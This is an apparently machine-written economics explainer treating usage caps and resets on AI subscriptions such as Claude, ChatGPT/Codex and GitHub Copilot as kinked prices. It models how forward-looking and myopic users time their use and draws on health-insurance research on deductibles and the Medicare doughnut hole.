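# Usage caps on AI subscriptions as kinked prices: how users time their use around caps and resets

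## How AI subscriptions limit use and where their prices kink

A usage cap on an AI subscription is the amount of use that the fee includes. Anthropic sells access to its assistant Claude for a flat monthly fee, as do OpenAI for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and GitHub for the programming assistant Copilot. Up to the cap, further requests cost the subscriber nothing. Beyond it, the provider refuses requests, charges for them or answers them with a weaker model until the full allowance resets at a set time. Economists call this price schedule kinked because a graph of the total bill against use is flat up to the cap and then bends. Health insurance and many broadband plans also have kinked schedules, and economists have long studied how people time their use around the kinks.

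### Tokens, allowances and resets

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (May 2026) treats the token as a unit of both computing and trade, and notes that tokens determine how long an answer takes, how much memory and processor time it uses and what it costs. A message is a much poorer measure of use, since one message can be a short question or an instruction that sets an agent to work for an hour. OpenAI estimates that a subscriber on its Plus plan can send 5 to 45 messages to the model GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to the lighter GPT-6 Luna. At either end of those ranges, a message to Astra uses roughly seventy times as much of the plan's allowance as a message to Luna.

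A subscription's allowance is the amount of use it includes in one period. When the allowance runs out, a hard cap stops the service, while a soft cap slows it, downgrades it or charges for more use. At the reset, the provider restores the full allowance, and any unused allowance does not carry over.

Subscribers usually see their allowance as a percentage on a meter, not as a number of tokens. FinOps LLM, a firm that audits AI spending, estimated the allowance's dollar value from logged requests. It valued the requests at the prices OpenAI charges software developers, who buy tokens through a programming interface (API), and divided the total by the percentage points the requests had used. If requests worth $6.70 move the meter by ten points, for example, the full allowance is worth $67. FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026) reports that $67 was the median for a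 week of Codex on Plus from August 2026, based on 27 weekly periods. The sample is small, and OpenAI has since changed how it counts usage.

A limit on total use lets people save some of their allowance for later, but a limit on speed does not. Under a weekly allowance, every request on Monday leaves less for Thursday. A developer buying tokens through an API can typically send only so many per minute, and how many they send in one minute doesn't change how many they can send later. The five-hour allowances that Anthropic and OpenAI use fall somewhere between. In guidance for government customers, Anthropic describes its five-hour window as a limit on use "in a short burst" and its seven-day window as a limit on the week's total. Providers tend to call all of these "rate limits", so subscribers can't tell from the name alone whether they can save use for later. Claude also has length limits,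 which restrict how much text a single conversation can hold, but these don't reset or affect the price.

### The rules in late 2026

**Claude.** Most paid Claude plans have both a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. According to Anthropic, the five-hour period starts with the subscriber's first message, and the limit resets in full five hours later. The weekly limit, which Anthropic added on 28 August 2025, resets at a fixed time assigned to each account, regardless of when the subscriber starts work. Conversations on the website, in the desktop app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, count towards the same limits. The larger plans, Max and Ultra, also have a separate weekly limit for the Fable model. Ultra accounts that Anthropic has verified have no five-hour limit.

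A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait, upgrade or continue on paid "usage credits". Under the terms in Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, requests beyond the limit cost the standard API rate if credits are switched on, until the subscriber reaches a monthly spending limit or the prepaid balance runs out. The usual resets continue, so a subscriber who starts paying in the middle of a five-hour period stops paying extra when the next allowance arrives, provided some of the weekly allowance is left. Credits bought before 7 December 2026 do not expire; those bought from that date generally expire after twelve months. Anthropic also sells discounted bundles of credits, worth up to $2,000 a month on Pro and Max, after which the standard rate applies. Its suggestions for saving money include planning intensive work around the five-hour windows, which encourages subscribers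 to shift when they use the service.

**ChatGPT and Codex.** Until late 2026, OpenAI counted ordinary ChatGPT conversations separately from the work of its agents, Codex and ChatGPT Work (which produces things like reports and spreadsheets). *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) points out that a subscriber who had used up Codex while building an app could still discuss the problem with ChatGPT's more powerful "Thinking" models. From December, the Plus, Pro and Business plans have one allowance for both products, measured in tokens, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Instant chat, the quick everyday mode, does not draw on it.

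On 1 December, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* described the single allowance as already in place and quoted a subscriber who complained of using a quarter of a five-hour quota in seven minutes. *OpenAI Sets Global Reset for ChatGPT Work and Codex Usage Limits* (Faisal, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was still widening the rollout. OpenAI has not published the size of the combined allowance, but even if it is no smaller, the merger makes the cap more restrictive for anyone who used to keep one product in reserve for when the other ran out.

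The length of the period depends on the plan. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* lists a monthly allowance for Go, five-hour and weekly allowances for Plus and standard Business accounts, and only a weekly one for Pro. FinOps LLM found that a new Codex week begins with the first request after the old one has ended, so a subscriber who returns two days after a week ends still has seven days to use the new allowance. A Claude subscriber who does the same may have only five days to use a full weekly allowance.

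An OpenAI subscriber who reaches the limit can wait, upgrade, buy credits or, in some cases, use a reset. OpenAI draws on credits only after the included usage runs out, according to its *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, and credits expire twelve months after purchase. OpenAI posts credit rates by model for its Word, Excel and PowerPoint tools. GPT-6 Astra costs 250 credits per million input tokens and 1,250 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.6 Luna costs 5 and 30. A task that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 therefore costs 7.5 credits on Astra and 0.16 on Luna. Once the included usage runs out, the choice of model affects the bill at least as much as the number of requests.

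Besides scheduled resets, OpenAI provides three other kinds. It sometimes refills many accounts at once, with no action by users. It also grants banked resets, which subscribers can save and apply when they choose, before they expire. A full banked reset restores the plan's main Codex allowances to 100 percent, but subscribers can redeem it manually only when at least one of those allowances has fallen below 80 percent. Some Plus and Pro subscribers can also buy a reset. According to OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets*, the purchase brings the normal weekly allowance forward rather than adding a second one. Someone who buys with 60 percent of the week's allowance left gains only the missing 40 percent, and the next automatic reset moves to seven days after their first request following the purchase.

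**GitHub Copilot.** GitHub used to give subscribers a monthly allowance of "premium requests". On 1 June 2026 it replaced these with AI Credits, which subscribers use up according to the tokens a task consumes and the model's API price. The monthly plans GitHub (2026) announced include credits equal to their price: $10 for Pro, $39 for Pro+, $19 for each Business seat and $39 for each Enterprise seat. One credit is worth one cent, according to Licensing School's *GitHub Copilot moves to usage-based billing*, so Pro includes 1,000 a month. Unused credits do not roll over, according to devtake's *GitHub Copilot kills premium requests on June 1*. Code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types, still use no credits.

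Subscribers on paid plans can buy more credits when theirs run out. Companies can pool the credits of all their staff, and their administrators decide whether work beyond the pool continues at the published rates or stops. The cap then applies to the organisation rather than to each person, so an employee who works heavily in the first week may use up credits that a colleague needs in the fourth, unless an administrator has set individual budgets. Subscribers who had paid for a year in advance kept the older premium-request terms until their plans expired, so GitHub has run both systems at once for some months.

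### Why providers cap use

Providers most often say they limit use because they are short of computing capacity. In *Beyond rate limits*, OpenAI engineer Jonah Cohen (2026) writes that limits smooth demand and keep access fair, and that simply raising them would have left the company without enough capacity to serve everyone. The article also describes the system that now moves users from limits to credits within a single request. Anthropic's limits are also hard to explain as anything but rationing, because they were tighter at peak hours and loosened when the company gained capacity. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic announced access to more than 300 megawatts of new capacity and, on the same day, doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and dropped the peak-hour reduction.

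Heavy users are a related problem, and agents have made it worse. GitHub explained that under the old Copilot system, a quick question and a coding session that ran unattended for hours could cost the subscriber the same, with GitHub absorbing the difference. OpenAI sold a $200 Pro plan as twenty times the Plus allowance. Based on FinOps LLM's figures, a fully used week would then be worth about $1,340 at API prices, or about $5,800 a month. This projection assumes that the weekly allowance scales as the five-hour one does, and API prices are not the same as OpenAI's costs. Even so, the flat fee would be difficult to sustain if most subscribers used their full allowance.

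Caps also sort customers into plans. Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin analyze this in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, and Smolin explains the argument in *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026). A provider does not know how much a customer values the service and cannot see how the customer divides tokens among tasks. But the value that tokens create scales predictably enough that one number, the customer's overall demand for computing, can stand in for all those tasks. The provider can then offer a menu of token budgets at different prices, and customers reveal their demand by choosing. Depending on conditions, the best design may be a wallet of credits that users spend until it is empty, a commitment to a minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens, or a subscription fee combined with a price per token.

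If plans are designed to sort light users from heavy ones, heavy users should pay more in total but less per token. OpenAI's plans fit this prediction in September 2026. The $100 plan included five times the Plus allowance and the $200 plan included twenty times, so the price of each Plus-sized share fell from $20 to $10. Copilot's individual plans do not fit it, since Pro and Pro+ both include a dollar of credits per dollar of fee. Sorting also explains the size of the allowances better than it explains the resets, because a yearly allowance could separate light users from heavy ones just as well as a weekly one. Short periods make more sense as a way to spread the load on the machines.

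### The price of the next request

The spot price is what a user pays today for the next unit of use. It can differ greatly from the average price, which for a subscriber includes the monthly fee. A kink is a level of cumulative use at which the spot price changes abruptly.

A Claude Pro subscriber with usage credits switched off faces a hard cap. If the subscriber sends a first message at 9:00 and uses up the five-hour allowance by 11:30, the spot price is zero until 11:30. It is then effectively infinite, because the subscriber cannot buy an individual request at any price, until the allowance resets at 14:00 and the spot price returns to zero. The effect on the subscriber depends on the time left until the reset, which is two and a half hours here but four days if the weekly allowance runs out three days in. Because both allowances apply at once, the spot price is zero only while both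 have something left. Recorded use may end somewhat above a limit, since Codex can finish a task already under way when the allowance runs out, within fair-use limits, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

Paid overage replaces the wall with a step. On Copilot Pro, a subscriber who allows extra spending and uses *x* credits in a month pays

10 + 0.01 × max(0, *x* − 1,000) dollars.

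The first 1,000 credits are covered by the $10 subscription, and each credit after that costs a cent, so the price kinks at 1,000. A subscriber who uses 600 credits pays $10, and one who uses 1,500 pays $15. If the subscriber has also set a budget of, say, $20 for extra use, there is a second kink at 3,000 credits, where they can't use any more. Claude's discounted bundles add a smaller kink in between, where the price rises from the reduced rate to the standard one.

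With a downgrade, the money price of a request stays at zero on both sides of the kink, but the quality of the answer drops past the cap. Copilot worked this way until June 2026, when GitHub stopped letting users who had spent their premium requests continue with a cheaper model. ChatGPT still has a similar arrangement, since Instant chat remains available to subscribers who have used up the shared allowance. Suppose a user values the strong model's answer to a question at $1.00 and the weak model's answer at 60 cents. Past the cap, the user loses 40 cents on that question, which acts much like a price of 40 cents. A subscriber who asks a simple question that both models answer equally well loses nothing, while one with a long programming job that the weaker model cannot do loses the job's whole value, as under a hard cap.

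In all three cases, the next unit gets more expensive or lower in quality as a subscriber uses more within a period. Lump-sum purchases are the exception. A subscriber who upgrades or buys a reset pays once, and the next request is free again.

Health insurance prices usually move in the opposite direction, falling as a patient uses more care. Under a plan with a $1,500 deductible, for example, the patient pays the first $1,500 of care each year in full. The patient then pays 20 percent of each bill until their payments for the year reach the out-of-pocket maximum of $4,000, after which the insurer pays everything. The spot price of a dollar's worth of care starts at one dollar, falls to 20 cents after $1,500 of care, and falls to zero after $14,000, when the patient has paid $1,500 + 0.2 × $12,500 = $4,000. It returns to one dollar on 1 January.

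Research on patients is useful for thinking about AI subscribers because both groups face price schedules that have kinks and reset. But a patient who expects an expensive year can expect cheaper care once the early bills are paid, whereas a subscriber who expects a heavy week can expect to pay more or be locked out before the week ends.

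## What an unspent unit of allowance is worth

Below the cap, a subscriber pays nothing for another request, but in a heavy week the request uses up allowance that would be useful later. The shadow price of a unit of allowance is the value a user gives up later by using the unit now. It is zero for someone who will have plenty left at the reset, but for someone who will run out on Friday, it is already positive on Monday, even though most of the week's allowance remains.

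*Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband* (Nevo, Turner and Williams, 2015) shows how a household should use a monthly data allowance when each gigabyte beyond it costs extra. Copilot's credits have the same price schedule, and a hard cap is the same problem with an overage price too high for anyone to pay. The solution works backwards from the reset.

### Working back from the reset

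Suppose a subscription includes *K* units of use over *T* days, and each unit beyond *K* costs *p* dollars. Suppose also that using *c* units in a day is worth 12*c* − *c*²/2 dollars to a user. The next unit is worth 12 − *c* dollars, which is $12 at the start of the day, $2 after ten units and nothing after twelve. This user would stop at twelve even with no limit, because more answers wouldn't be worth the time spent asking for them.

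The last day before the reset is the easiest to solve, since whatever remains that night expires. Call the remaining allowance that morning *R*. A user with 12 units or more takes 12 and lets the rest go, so an extra unit of allowance would be worth nothing. A user with fewer than 12 spends all of them and then decides whether to buy more. If the next unit is worth less than *p*, the user stops there, and one more unit of allowance would have been worth 12 − *R*. If it is worth more than *p*, the user keeps buying until the next unit is worth only *p*, and one more unit of allowance would have saved *p* dollars. The shadow price on the last day is therefore

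min(*p*, max(0, 12 − *R*)).

One day earlier, the user has to split *R* between two days. A unit used today is worth 12 − *c* and costs tomorrow's shadow price. If it is worth more than it costs, the user gains by moving a unit from tomorrow to today, and if it is worth less, by moving one the other way. The best split makes the two equal. As the days are alike, each gets half, and under a hard cap the shadow price is 12 − *R*/2. The same step, repeated for earlier days, gives the shadow price with *n* days left:

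min(*p*, max(0, 12 − *R*/*n*)).

Users need to know how much allowance is left per day until the reset. Under a hard cap, a user with 20 unspent units faces a shadow price of $2 per unit if the reset is two days away and $8 if it is five days away.

Suppose a plan has a hard cap of 70 units a week. A forward-looking user (one who takes the shadow price into account) spends 10 units a day, and the shadow price is $2 every day. Each day's use is worth $70. Unlimited use would be worth $72 a day, so the cap costs this user $14 over the week.

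A myopic user responds only to the spot price, which is zero, and so uses 12 units a day. That takes 60 units over the first five days, leaving 10 for the sixth and none for the seventh. Compared with unlimited use, the user loses $2 on the sixth day and $72 on the seventh, or $74 in total. Both users get 70 units, so the myopic user's extra $60 loss comes entirely from timing. On each of the first five days, the myopic user spent the eleventh and twelfth units on tasks worth less than $2 a unit, which left none on the seventh day for work worth up to $12 a unit.

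Paid overage greatly reduces the loss from poor planning. If extra units cost $1, the forward-looking user takes 11 a day, pays for 7 of them and ends the week $10.50 worse off than with unlimited use. The myopic user takes 12 a day for five days and 11 on each of the last two, pays for 12 units and ends up $13 worse off. The loss from failing to look ahead is therefore $2.50, compared with $60 without paid overage. For a user who will exceed the allowance, the shadow price equals the overage price from the first day, before any charge appears. *Monetizing Edge Service in Mobile Internet Ecosystem* (2020) has the same result for mobile data: a single shadow price applies for the whole billing period and equals the overage fee if the customer's demand is large enough.

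### When the rest of the week is uncertain

Few people know on Monday what they will need on Friday. The rule then is to keep using allowance today until the next unit is worth no more than the shadow price the user expects tomorrow. Write *V*ₙ(*R*) for the expected value of the remaining *n* days with *R* units left, and *v*(*c*) for the value of today's use, which the user learns each morning. Then

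*V*ₙ(*R*) = E[ max over *c* of { *v*(*c*) − *p* × max(0, *c* − *R*) + *V*ₙ₋₁(max(0, *R* − *c*)) } ],

with *V*₀ = 0 because unused allowance expires. The terms in braces are the value of today's use, the bill for any overage and the value of what remains for later. Nevo and colleagues solve an equation of this form backwards from day 30, with a random change each day in how much the household wants to use. They do not discount later days, because a billing month is short.

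Suppose a subscriber with a hard cap has 20 units and two days left. Today's ideal use is 12 units, as before. Tomorrow's is 8 if the day is quiet and 20 if it is busy, with equal probability. On either day, the next unit is worth that day's ideal minus the amount already used that day. If the subscriber uses *c* units today, where *c* is at most 12, the remaining 20 − *c* will cover a quiet day, so the shadow price will be zero. On a busy day the subscriber will use all of the remainder, and the next unit would be worth 20 − (20 − *c*), which is *c*. The expected shadow price is *c*/2. Today's next unit is worth 12 − *c*, and setting that equal to *c*/2 gives *c* = 8.

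So the subscriber takes 8 units today and keeps 12. If tomorrow is busy, all 12 get used. If it is quiet, 4 expire. A good plan can involve this waste. A subscriber who took 12 units today would never waste any, but would have only 8 for a busy day, and the two days would be worth $152 on average instead of $164. Uncertainty also makes people save more than they would for an average day. Someone who knew that tomorrow's ideal use would be 14, the midpoint of 8 and 20, would take 9 units today. Keeping a little extra is worthwhile because spare allowance can be very valuable on a busy day and is at worst worth nothing on a quiet one.

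If the subscriber could buy extra units at $3 each, they would have less reason to save. The last unit would cost $3 on a busy day and nothing on a quiet one, so the expected shadow price would be $1.50 and today's use would rise to 10.5 units. In general, the shadow price is about the overage price multiplied by the chance of exceeding the allowance. This is approximate because some users will stop exactly at the allowance.

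A cap can therefore restrain people who never reach it. Medicare Part D, the US government's drug insurance for older and disabled people, used to have a "doughnut hole", a range of yearly spending in which patients with standard coverage paid the full price themselves. Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf (2013), in *The Response of Drug Expenditures to Non-Linear Contract Design*, estimated that closing the hole would raise drug spending by $180 a person each year, or about 10 percent. Almost half of the increase would come from people whose spending would otherwise have stopped short of the hole. These estimates depend on how well a model of patients' choices describes the way people look ahead. If AI subscribers behave similarly, counting the accounts that hit a limit would understate how many people the limit affects.

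Nevo and colleagues derive different patterns of use for heavy, light and intermediate users. Heavy users who are nearly certain to exceed the allowance should act as though they were paying the overage price throughout, so their use should stay level. Light users should also stay level, perhaps with a small rise at the end as the last risk of exceeding the allowance disappears. Intermediate users should respond to both the date and how much they have used, cutting back after a heavy start and using more after a light one.

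Across all users, these movements should roughly cancel. In the two-day example, the subscriber uses 4 units less than the ideal today. Tomorrow the shortfall will be zero or 8, which again averages 4. With values of this shape, a large group of forward-looking subscribers would not, on average, use more early or late in the period, although individuals would speed up or slow down depending on how their weeks went.

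### Backlogs and the reset

The 4 leftover units in the example expired because the subscriber had nothing else worth doing that day. Many subscribers also have work that could be done this week or next, such as writing tests for old code or cleaning up documentation. Economists use the term intertemporal substitution for moving use from one time to another because the price differs.

Suppose next week will be like the 70-unit week above, when a unit of allowance is worth $2. If the subscriber does 4 units of next week's work on the quiet evening, that work uses up allowance that was about to expire. It also frees 4 units for next week, worth a little under $2 each. This is pull-forward, doing something before the reset that would otherwise have come after it. Working early has costs of its own, since the instructions may change or the subscriber may have to stay up late. Pull-forward is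 worthwhile when

next period's shadow price − today's shadow price > the cost per unit of working early.

A subscriber who never comes near the cap gains nothing by doing next week's work early, however much allowance is about to expire, because the allowance this frees up next week would also go unused. A subscriber who has already run out has no allowance left for next week's work. Only subscribers who have allowance left this week and expect to run short next week have a real reason to move work forward.

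A backlog also leads people to use less earlier in the period. If leftover units can go to backlog work worth $2 a unit, the shadow price on a quiet day is $2 instead of zero, and the subscriber in the example uses about 7.3 units on the first day instead of 8. Saving is less risky when leftover units have a good use, so people use more of the allowance just before the reset.

A user who has run out of allowance has an incentive to postpone tasks. The myopic user above had no allowance on the seventh day. If that day's tasks lose nothing by waiting, the user can move them to the following week, and 70 units must then cover eight days' worth of work. A user who planned that second week well would give 8.75 units to each day's worth of tasks, and the shadow price would rise from $2 to $3.25. Over the two weeks, the bad planning in the first would cost $16.25 instead of $60. Waiting usually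 lowers a task's value, though. The loss is probably small when a five-hour allowance resets in an hour, and large when a weekly allowance has four days to run and a deadline falls before the reset.

Use rises after a reset if people have postponed work, and falls if they have pulled work forward. The change in the shadow price has similar effects even when no work is shifted between months. Nevo and colleagues assume that fresh online content arrives every day, so households in their model never carry a task over. They still expect use to rise after the reset for households that finished the month close to the allowance, because the shadow price has just dropped. They expect use to fall for households that finished far below it, because the new month might be heavy, which raises the shadow price. Households that go well over the allowance every month should not react. The broadband records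 in the study broadly fit these predictions.

### A price that falls with use

Under a health insurance deductible, the spot price overstates what care really costs a patient who looks ahead. Suppose the insurer pays for everything beyond the deductible. A dollar of care in March costs the patient a dollar and also brings the end of the deductible a dollar closer. If the patient gets past the deductible later in the year, that dollar would have been due anyway, so the care in March was in effect free. If the patient never gets past it, the care cost a dollar. With *q* as the chance of passing the deductible before the year ends, the expected cost of another dollar of care is

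1 − *q*.

Economists call this the future price, the price a person expects to pay for the last unit they buy in the period. The formula applies only to small purchases. A patient with $500 of the deductible left pays only $500 for a $10,000 operation, and the operation itself takes the patient past the deductible.

Phelps, Keeler and Newhouse (1977), in *Deductibles and the Demand for Medical Care Services*, modeled the patient's year as a series of decisions under uncertainty. They found that the price the patient perceives falls along a curve as the patient gets closer to meeting the deductible. They also concluded that raising the deductible above a certain size probably does little more to reduce demand. The formula suggests this is because, when hardly anyone expects to pass the deductible, the future price is already close to a dollar and can't go much higher.

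Ellis (1986), in *Rational Behavior in the Presence of Coverage Ceilings and Deductibles*, showed that patients should act on the expected end-of-year price if they are risk-neutral and changes in their wealth do not affect how much care they want. When Ellis allowed for risk aversion and for care that comes in large, indivisible amounts, the expected end-of-year price was still close to the true shadow price for plausible insurance plans. The analysis also covers coverage ceilings, beyond which the price to the patient rises, as it does for a user at an AI cap.

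Under this formula, patients who all pay the same at the clinic can face very different future prices. In an example from Aron-Dine, Einav and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, 80 percent of employees who join a plan in February pass the deductible by December, compared with 40 percent of those who join in August. The future price of a dollar of care is therefore 20 cents for the February group and 60 cents for the August group. If patients still paid 20 percent of their bills after the deductible, the February group's future price would be 36 cents, because they would have a 20 percent chance of paying the full dollar and an 80 percent chance of paying 20 cents.

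An earlier working paper with the same main title, by Aron-Dine, Einav and colleagues (2012), illustrates the effect on spending with an imagined patient who has a 20 percent chance each week of a medical problem that costs $50 to treat. Half of these problems do $50 of harm if untreated, and the other half do $45. A myopic patient below the deductible treats only the more harmful kind and spends $60 on average in the first twelve weeks. A forward-looking patient compares $45 of harm with $50 multiplied by the future price, and so also treats the milder problems if the chance of passing the deductible is above about 10 percent. That patient then spends $120 on average over the same period, although both patients face the same spot price and have the same health.

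A patient below a deductible and a subscriber below a cap should therefore both act on the price they expect to face at the end of the period. But heavy use early in the period gives the patient reason to get more care and the subscriber reason to slow down.

### Users who look only partly ahead

People can fall anywhere between planning perfectly and ignoring the future. An impatient user cares a little less about each day than about the one before it. A present-biased user gives today more weight than any later day, so they plan to be careful tomorrow but change the plan when tomorrow comes. The table shows how each would spend 70 units over seven days under a hard cap. The impatient user values each day at 90 percent of the day before. The present-biased user gives every later day half the weight of today, and each morning expects to spread what is left after today evenly over the remaining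 days. The loss is relative to unlimited use, with all days counted equally.

| User | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $14.00 |
| Impatient | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 9.3 | $14.60 |
| Present-biased | 10.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 7.2 | $19.10 |
| Myopic | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 0 | $74.00 |

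Every user except the forward-looking one front-loads, using more early in the period than late. Discounting value by a tenth for each day of waiting is extreme impatience, but it shifts use only slightly toward the start of the period. Present bias does more harm, mostly on the last day. Daily use does not rise in any row as the allowance runs down.

The doughnut hole is the closest thing in health insurance to an AI cap, because the price rose with use. In 2008, patients with standard coverage paid about 25 percent of drug costs until their total annual spending reached $2,510. They then paid the higher price until their own payments reached $4,050. Dalton, Gowrisankaran and Town (2015), in *Salience, Myopia, and Complex Dynamic Incentives*, worked out how different kinds of patients should behave as they approached the hole.

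A patient who is sure to end the year in the coverage gap pays $25 at the counter for a $100 prescription in March. That prescription also uses up $100 of subsidized spending, so a later $100 prescription will cost $100 instead of $25. The March prescription therefore really costs $25 plus $75, the same $100 it would cost inside the gap. A forward-looking patient should buy at about the same rate before and after the price goes up. A very impatient one should cut back gradually throughout the subsidized range. A present-biased patient should buy at a steady rate while the gap is far off, less when it is near, and then at a steady lower rate inside it. One who ignores the coming price should buy as usual until the gap begins and then cut back sharply. Dalton and colleagues do not expect any of these patients to buy faster as they approach the gap.

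Aron-Dine and colleagues mention that myopic-looking behavior can come from extreme present bias, from not knowing or not thinking about how the plan works, or from a shortage of cash. A patient who expects to pass the deductible may still skip a $150 doctor's visit in January because she doesn't have the money. Under an AI cap, the early units are already paid for, so a shortage of cash can stop a subscriber from buying overage but can't explain why someone used up the allowance by Wednesday. Inattention and present bias can explain that, and a clear meter would help with inattention more than with present bias.

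### Do users speed up before a cap?

Caio Gomes, who works at the Brazilian retailer Magalu, expects subscribers to use their allowance faster as they approach the cap, and also as they approach the reset with allowance to spare. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) compares companies that sell capped subscriptions to insurers, since both collect a fixed fee and then bear uncertain costs up to a limit. The comparison is mainly about how much money the seller should hold in reserve, but it extends to how customers behave. Patients who reach the out-of-pocket maximum bring optional treatment forward while it is free. Gomes accepts that an AI subscriber's price rises at the threshold, whereas a patient's falls, but argues that "the kink itself produces the same intertemporal substitution response", meaning that people use more while the price is low.

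Unlike a patient approaching the threshold, a subscriber saves no money by reaching the cap sooner. The patient's care is free from the threshold until 31 December, so reaching it earlier leaves more of the year with free care. The subscriber's low-priced units come first, and there are the same number of them however quickly they are used. A Copilot Pro bill depends on the month's total credits, not on when they are spent, so moving 100 credits' worth of work from the 20th to the 5th saves nothing. Under a hard cap, hurrying reduces the value the user gets. The user who has paced the week has 30 units for the last three days and gets $210 of value by using 10 a day, compared with $198 by using 12, 12 and 6.

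The two kinds of kink also affect where people stop. If overage costs $1 in the 70-unit week, everyone whose ideal use is between 70 and 77 units should stop at exactly 70, because the next unit is worth something to them but less than a dollar. When the price falls at a threshold, few people should stop there. A patient who was willing to pay full price for the last bit of care before the deductible ran out will usually want more once care gets cheaper. Einav and Finkelstein (2017), in a lecture also titled *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, report a cluster of patients whose yearly spending ended near the start of the doughnut hole, which suggests that people held back there.

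This weakens the evidence Gomes relies on. One of the studies Gomes cites for behavior near an out-of-pocket maximum used the Part D data in which that cluster appears. Aron-Dine and colleagues, also cited by Gomes, measured how much care people used just after joining a plan, when most were far from any threshold. Both studies support the idea that people respond to future prices, but neither shows people speeding up before a price increase. In the same discussion, Gomes also predicts a "contraction of consumption" in the days before the cap binds. A forward-looking subscriber would cut back like this after a heavy start to the week, but couldn't also be speeding up at the same time.

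Some subscribers will still use more before the cap than after it. The difference is extreme for myopic users and mild for impatient and present-biased users. In a chart of average daily use, this could look like a rush followed by a collapse, even though the myopic user in the table uses the same 12 units on the fifth day, when close to the cap, as on the first.

Subscribers can have reasons to use their allowance sooner that do not come from the kink. If a provider announces that requests will use twice as much allowance from Friday, a subscriber should move work to Thursday, because the change takes effect on Friday however much the subscriber uses. The chance of a surprise reset, when the provider refills allowances without notice, can also be a reason to save less.

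The second claim, that users speed up before the reset, is more convincing. A subscriber with 30 percent of the week's allowance left on the last evening can make requests until the reset without leaving less for later. After the reset, using allowance may again mean going short later in the week. A patient who has passed the out-of-pocket maximum by December is in much the same position, so the comparison with health insurance works here. Users still need work worth doing, and a tight enough week ahead to make doing it early worthwhile. Gomes, who proposes tests on usage logs but does not run them, expects the rush to be concentrated among power users. Under a hard cap, though, power users are the most likely to have run out by then. Moderate users who have an occasional heavy week are more likely to have both allowance left over and a reason to use it.

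## Whether patients respond to today's price or the price they expect later

Until a patient meets the deductible, the spot price of care is higher than the future price. Economists have used this gap to find out how far ahead people look when a price depends on their past use. A patient who ignores the future price uses too little care early in the year, the opposite of a subscriber who uses up the allowance too soon.

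### The RAND experiment

The best-known estimate of how price affects the use of medical care comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran from 1974 until the early 1980s. RAND, a research organization, randomly assigned about 2,500 American families to insurance plans, so sicker families could not choose the more generous ones. Depending on the plan, a family paid anywhere from nothing to nearly all of each bill until its payments for the year reached a maximum. The maximum was 5, 10 or 15 percent of the family's income, up to $750 or $1,000. The standard estimate is an elasticity of −0.2, meaning that a 10 percent higher price reduces the use of care by about 2 percent.

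That figure treats each plan as having one price, but a family's share of the bill affected both its spot price and its future price. Suppose two families each expect to need $3,000 of care in a year and have a maximum of $1,000. One pays 95 percent of its bills and reaches the maximum after about $1,050 of care. The other pays 25 percent and would need $4,000 of care to reach it. Early in the year, the first family's spot price is 95 cents per dollar of care and its future price is zero, while the second family's spot and future prices are both 25 cents. The first family will use less care than the second if both are myopic, and more if both look ahead.

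Only about 20 to 30 percent of families reached their maximum in a given year. For a family sure to stay below its maximum, the spot price and the future price are the same, so its response to a higher price doesn't show whether it looks ahead.

Some researchers have used the experiment's records to test which price families responded to. Keeler and Rolph, two of the original investigators, checked whether families spent more as they got closer to the maximum, and could not rule out that families considered only the current price. RAND had also assigned the maximums at random, which gave Aron-Dine and colleagues another test. If only the current price matters, early use should not depend on how likely a family is to reach free care later. Their estimate suggested some foresight, but with 1,490 families it was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that there was none.

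Diaz Campo (2021), in *Dynamic Moral Hazard in Nonlinear Health Insurance Contracts*, got a clearer result by following each family from week to week. A family that looks ahead should use less care when it is far from its maximum and when few weeks remain, because it is then unlikely to reach free care in time. Both patterns should disappear once the family reaches the maximum. The records fit these predictions. Families had joined the experiment at different times of year, so Diaz Campo could separate the effect of the weeks remaining from that of the season.

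Diaz Campo then built a model of families' weekly choices to study the extra care that people use because they have insurance. About 40 percent of this extra care came from families taking future prices into account, and the rest from the lower spot price. The model assumes that families look ahead, so the 40 percent measures how much foresight adds to the use of care, not how many families look ahead. In simulations of employers' plans, people were better off when deductibles and maximums reset more than once a year, because a longer period gives families more chance to reach free care.

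### Employees who join late in the year

Aron-Dine and colleagues found a situation in which the future price varies while the spot price stays the same. Employers' health plans in the United States typically reset on 1 January, but an employee who joins in October still faces the whole year's deductible. The first visit to the doctor costs full price whichever month the employee joined. The October joiner has only three months to get past the deductible, however, and so faces a higher future price than someone who joined in January. If patients respond only to the spot price, both employees should use the same amount of care in their first months.

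The study covers 102,022 employees who joined a plan at one of three large companies between February and October. About a third chose a plan with a deductible, which ranged from $150 to $300 for a single person. Aron-Dine and colleagues calculated the future price from the share of joiners who had passed the deductible by December. That price averaged 51 to 54 cents per dollar of care for employees who joined between February and April, and 78 to 81 cents for those who joined between August and October.

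Joining dates could matter for other reasons, since flu is seasonal and a company may hire different kinds of people in spring and autumn. The other two-thirds of employees were in plans without a deductible, where the future price hardly changes with the joining date. Aron-Dine and colleagues used this group to remove seasonal differences, assuming that the time of year affects members of both kinds of plan alike.

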